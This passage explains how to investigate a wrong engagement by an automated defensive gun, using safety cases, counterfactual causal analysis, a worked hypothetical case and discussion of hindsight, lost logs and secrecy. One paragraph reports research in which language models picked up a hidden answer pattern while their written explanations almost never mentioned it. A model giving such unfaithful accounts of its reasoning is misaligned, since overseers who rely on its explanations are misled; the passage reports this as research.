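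*Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (Greenwell, Strunk and Knight, 2004) uses the safety case as a framework for analysing failures, and Greenwell later developed the idea into a method called Pandora. Investigators start with the safety case as it stood before the failure, or reconstruct one if nobody wrote it. They work down from the top claim, looking for claims that the failure contradicts and for the fallacies that made those claims seem justified. They then repair the argument and turn the repairs into recommendations. For Guam, the faulty step would be inferring that the installation worked because the program worked. The same inference appears in the gun's case at claim 2.1, which requires the gun on the ship to have the same version and settings as the gun in the trials.

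Pandora relies on the view of Greenwell and colleagues that a failure results either from an event that the case's authors anticipated and considered rare enough, or from one they didn't anticipate, which means their argument was defective. A mistake by the crew can be hard to classify this way. If the gun's case includes a rate at which sailors forget to load the codes, a forgotten load is an anticipated event, but if the authors merely assumed that sailors follow the procedure, the same lapse counts as a defect in the argument.

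An investigator may also find a fallacy that had nothing to do with the accident. Greenwell and colleagues found 29 fallacies in nine pages when they had no accident to explain. Anyone who searches a case after a shooting will probably find some too, and needs another way to tell whether they contributed to it.

### Testing causes with counterfactuals

Why-Because Analysis, which Ladkin began developing in the 1990s, tests whether one fact was a necessary causal factor of another. The analyst lists the relevant facts, typically between 20 and 150, and asks of each pair, A and B, whether B would still have happened in the nearest possible world without A. If not, A is a necessary causal factor of B. The analyst then draws the results as a graph and checks that the factors leading to each event are together enough to explain it.

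"Nearest" means that everything else stays as close as possible to what happened. Ladkin uses his own name as an example. His parents could easily have called him Frederick, one of his father's names, but he could have been a Smith only if the whole family had a different history. Similarly, an analyst can sensibly ask what the gun would have done with current codes, but not what it would have done in a navy that had never bought guns.

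Many failures are omissions. Ladkin counts an omission as a possible cause only if some norm required the action. A sailor's failure to load the codes counts because the procedure requires loading them, but the same sailor's failure to telephone the helicopter's squadron counts only if a rule required the call. An assurance case is useful here because it lists things that should have been true.

The test can mislead when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose a helicopter's transponder is dead and the gun also holds old codes. The gun would still have received no valid reply if only the transponder had worked, and no reply at all if only the codes had been current. Neither fault passes the test by itself, although together they explain the lack of a valid reply. The analyst therefore has to test combinations of faults as well.

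### A procedure for one decision

The steps below combine these methods with the four findings an investigator can reach about a harmful action. They are not an official standard.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the decision and the time | Names one action and puts all the clocks on one timeline | Firing log, radio recordings, known clock errors |
| 2. Recover the case | Finds the version in force at that time | Dated approvals, earlier versions, the evidence they cite |
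| 3. Match the configuration | Compares the real system with the one in the case | Fingerprints of the software and settings, loaded codes, installation and maintenance records |
| 4. Test each applicability condition | Marks it as held, failed or unknown | Track and sensor data, crew logs, training records, orders |
| 5. Examine the evidence | Looks for flaws at approval and for later information that weakened the case | Trial logs, the list of defeaters, reports from other users |
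| 6. Assign findings | Chooses one or more of the four and tests which failures made a difference | Results so far, replays of the event |
| 7. Mark what nobody can determine | Names each gap and the record that would have filled it | A list of records that are lost, withheld or never existed |

For example, on 12 May, two days after technicians installed version 4.3, the gun fires at a friendly helicopter whose transponder has failed. The pilot knew about the fault and was flying in the corridor for friendly flights, as the procedure requires. The helicopter is damaged but lands safely, so engineers can examine it.

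The reviewer first has to choose which decision to review. The commander decided to return the gun to automatic mode after the update, and the gun decided to fire. This review concerns the decision to fire. The gun's log puts the shot at 14:32:07, but its clock was 40 seconds fast, so the gun actually fired at 14:31:27. The ship's radio log has a warning about a friendly helicopter at 14:31:50, 23 seconds after the shot. Without the clock correction, the warning would appear to have come 17 seconds before the shot.

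**Step 2.** The authority approved the gun's case for version 4.2 in March. The makers had drafted a revision for version 4.3, but the authority did not approve it until 17 May, so the March case was still in force on 12 May. A reviewer who asks for the safety case in June will receive the revision, in which the software version looks correct. SCSC advises authors to control versions so that nobody confuses a current case with an obsolete one. A reviewer of a past event needs the version in force at the time, even if it is now obsolete, and the evidence it cited.

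**Step 3.** The stored fingerprint confirms version 4.3, so the configuration differed from the one in the March case. How much this matters depends on what the makers changed, and *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that many safety engineers have no methodical way to trace the effect of a change through an argument. Here the makers altered how the classifier handles slow tracks, so the 3,000 old trials no longer support the claim. If the makers now run 3,000 new trials without an error, they will have good evidence that version 4.3 is accurate, but not that anyone had grounds to rely on it on 12 May.

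**Step 4.** The reviewer checks all 11 conditions.

| Condition | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and settings | Version 4.3 | Failed |
| 2. Radar and IFF equipment | Self-tests passed, and the radar position matches the helicopter's own | Held |
| 3. IFF codes | In date, and a test transponder on the mast replied correctly | Held |
| 4. Corridor | The helicopter was using it, but nobody saved the gun's stored copy | First half unknown |
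| 5. Automatic mode | On | Held |
| 6. Range | 3.1 kilometres | Held |
| 7. No IFF reply | None, because the transponder was dead | Held |
| 8. Track outside the corridor | 300 metres inside it | Failed |
| 9. Sea state | 3 | Held |
| 10. Similar traffic | Helicopters were rare in the trials | Doubtful |
| 11. Crew and procedure | Training up to date, but the loading log is gone | Unknown |

Condition 8 is surprising because the gun's rule should have made it ignore the track. The radar had placed the helicopter correctly, so either the gun was using an old corridor or version 4.3 applied the rule wrongly. To find out which, engineers replay the recorded radar data with each combination of software and corridor.

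| Software | Corridor for 12 May | Corridor for 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Version 4.3 | Holds fire | Fires |

The rule works in version 4.3, so the old corridor is the best explanation. But nobody recorded it directly, so the reviewer should call this explanation probable.

**Step 5.** The trial log contains 12 helicopters among the 3,000 tracks, and version 4.2 classified all 12 correctly. Those results alone are compatible with an error rate of up to 22 per cent. The reviewer also looks for anything that should have weakened the case between March and May, such as a report from another ship that its gun had reverted to an old corridor.

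Evidence can stop being valid even if nobody changes the equipment. In November 2025 an engine separated from UPS Flight 2976, a cargo aircraft, just after take-off. According to AVweb's guest post *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, American accident investigators criticised Boeing and the FAA for relying on an outdated design analysis and ignoring recent failure data when they approved longer intervals between inspections.

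The reviewer also has to look for unwritten assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers. The camera has to pick up their body heat through their clothes, so the employer may have to restrict what they wear. An explicit argument lets an auditor examine the reasoning behind such assumptions, which a list of completed tests wouldn't reveal.

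In step 6, the reviewer can report with certainty that the configuration differed, because of the software, and that the conditions differed, because the helicopter was inside the corridor. This rules out a residual failure. It is harder to decide whether the March claim ever had adequate support. The claim's error rate was an average, so 12 helicopters may have been enough if helicopters seldom reached the classifier, but nobody had good evidence that the gun could recognise a helicopter.

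Three facts pass the counterfactual test. The gun would not have fired if the transponder had worked, if the gun had stored the current corridor, or if it had still been running version 4.2. Causal analysis can't rank these facts, but the assurance case distinguishes between them. It includes transponder failure as an expected event and relies on the corridor to protect the aircraft when that happens, whereas the gun's lack of the current corridor and its change from version 4.2 were departures from the case.

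**Step 7.** The reviewer can't establish why the gun held an old corridor. A sailor may have forgotten to load the new one, which would be the crew's mistake, or version 4.3 may have restored a saved copy of the old one when the gun restarted, which would be the makers' fault. The loading log keeps entries for only 24 hours, and the ship saved its data after three days, so the relevant entries were gone. If engineers can make version 4.3 restore an old corridor in the laboratory, the second explanation becomes more plausible, but the test won't show that this happened on 12 May.

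Official bodies can find it hard to admit such a gap. After a small jet crashed, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first named its wing extensions and winglets as the probable cause. Their manufacturer, Tamarack, argued that the analysis had ignored important data. *Aviation Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXXVII* reports that the board took 27 months to reconsider. In February 2024, the board changed its finding to a roll that began "for reasons that could not be determined".

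### Hindsight and the law

People who know how an event ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to decide whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of the participants who were told that the flood had happened called the decision not to pay negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight did not solve the problem.

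Investigators can do better by withholding the outcome from a review panel. The panel could review records of ten encounters, each ending just before the decision, without knowing which encounters led to a wrong engagement. If most of the panel would also have let the gun fire at the helicopter, the investigators should be slow to blame the crew. This method won't work for an incident that every panel member recognises.

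The law of armed conflict also judges people by what they could have known. When Britain ratified the First Additional Protocol in 1998, it stated that commanders must decide on the basis of the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test in judging General Stanislav Galić, asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A commander may therefore be held responsible for not knowing something they could have learned by asking one question.

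A reviewer should judge the crew by what their screens and messages told them at the time, setting aside later information such as the replays. That information belongs in the findings about the system. Whether the assurance case covered the shot doesn't depend on what anyone could have known, because the gun held the wrong corridor either way.

The crew may have had no real chance to judge the shot while the gun was in automatic mode. The more important human decision came on 10 May, when the commander put the gun back into automatic mode after the update. The installation record on board showed version 4.3, but the approved case covered only 4.2. Whether the commander's decision was reasonable depends on what the technicians told the commander and how great the threat was that day. A ship expecting an attack might have been in more danger with the gun switched off.

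### Missing logs and later explanations

A missing log is evidence against someone only if it was more likely to go missing when that person was at fault. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the crew made a mistake. If crews who made a mistake lose the log 20 per cent of the time, and other crews 5 per cent of the time, its absence raises that probability to 80 per cent. But the gun's loading log overwrites itself after 24 hours whoever is at fault, so its absence leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

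Courts sometimes presume that a destroyed record would have harmed the party that destroyed it. This gives people a reason to keep records, but it settles a dispute without establishing what happened. Saving the records automatically is better. The gun could copy its settings, stored corridor and recent radar data to protected memory whenever it fires. Designers also have to convince crews that recording is safe. In the Gulf War, American commanders left their Patriot recorders unused because they feared recording would cause a shutdown.

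Reviewers also need to check the explanations people give afterwards. An honest witness can remember a real reading but place it at the wrong time, as a supervisor on the *Vincennes* did. Investigators should take each witness's statement separately, before the witness sees the recordings, and then compare the statements with the recordings.

Software can also produce convincing explanations that are wrong. Many methods for explaining image classifiers highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the result. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the internal settings of trained networks and found that some of these methods still highlighted much the same areas, so those highlights could not have been explaining what the networks had learned. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The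 models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

A reviewer can test an explanation by changing the input it mentions. If a tool attributes the helicopter's hostile classification to its speed, engineers can lower the speed in the recorded data and run version 4.3 again. They must also change the position data to match, or they would be testing the gun on a track that no real aircraft could produce. If the classification stays the same, the explanation is at best incomplete.

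### Secrecy and independent access

Parts of a weapon's case are worth keeping secret. An enemy who learns the position of the gun's corridor can fly a silent drone through it, and an enemy who knows which tracks the gun misclassifies can imitate them. But secrecy can also prevent outsiders from testing the case. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Relatives sued companies that had made the ship's defences, including the Phalanx gun. American appeals courts dismissed two of the suits, in 1991 and 1992, because the evidence involved state secrets.

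The first reason for independent access is conflicts of interest. The navy that approved the gun, the company that built it and the crew that used it would each prefer a finding that blames one of the others. Because of such a conflict, outsiders had to rely on Iran's account of its launcher after the loss of Flight PS752. Independent reviewers can also help when everyone is honest. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers mostly found different fallacies, so a second reviewer is likely to find problems that the first one missed.

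The objections are serious. Outsiders may not understand the weapon, and the people who do are often the ones who built it. The NTSB revised its finding on the jet because a manufacturer with a stake in the result challenged the analysis. Access also affects what witnesses will say. The US military promises confidentiality to some witnesses in its safety investigations and holds separate inquiries for legal and disciplinary purposes. A sailor who expects the helicopter's owner to read the interview may not admit to forgetting the corridor. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

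Most of these objections apply more strongly to publication than to giving access to a few security-cleared reviewers from outside the chain of command. These reviewers could examine the logs and order replays with the makers' help. The makers could comment on the draft but not change it. The public version could list each condition as held, failed or unknown, and leave out the corridor and the error rates.

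To make later checks possible, the navy could also send an outside body digital fingerprints of the assurance case, the logs and the stored settings as soon as the gun fires. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents of a large file, but a reviewer who gains access to the file years later can use the fingerprint to detect any change. This would stop anyone from presenting the revision of 17 May as the case in force on the 12th, though it wouldn't show whether the original log was accurate or complete.
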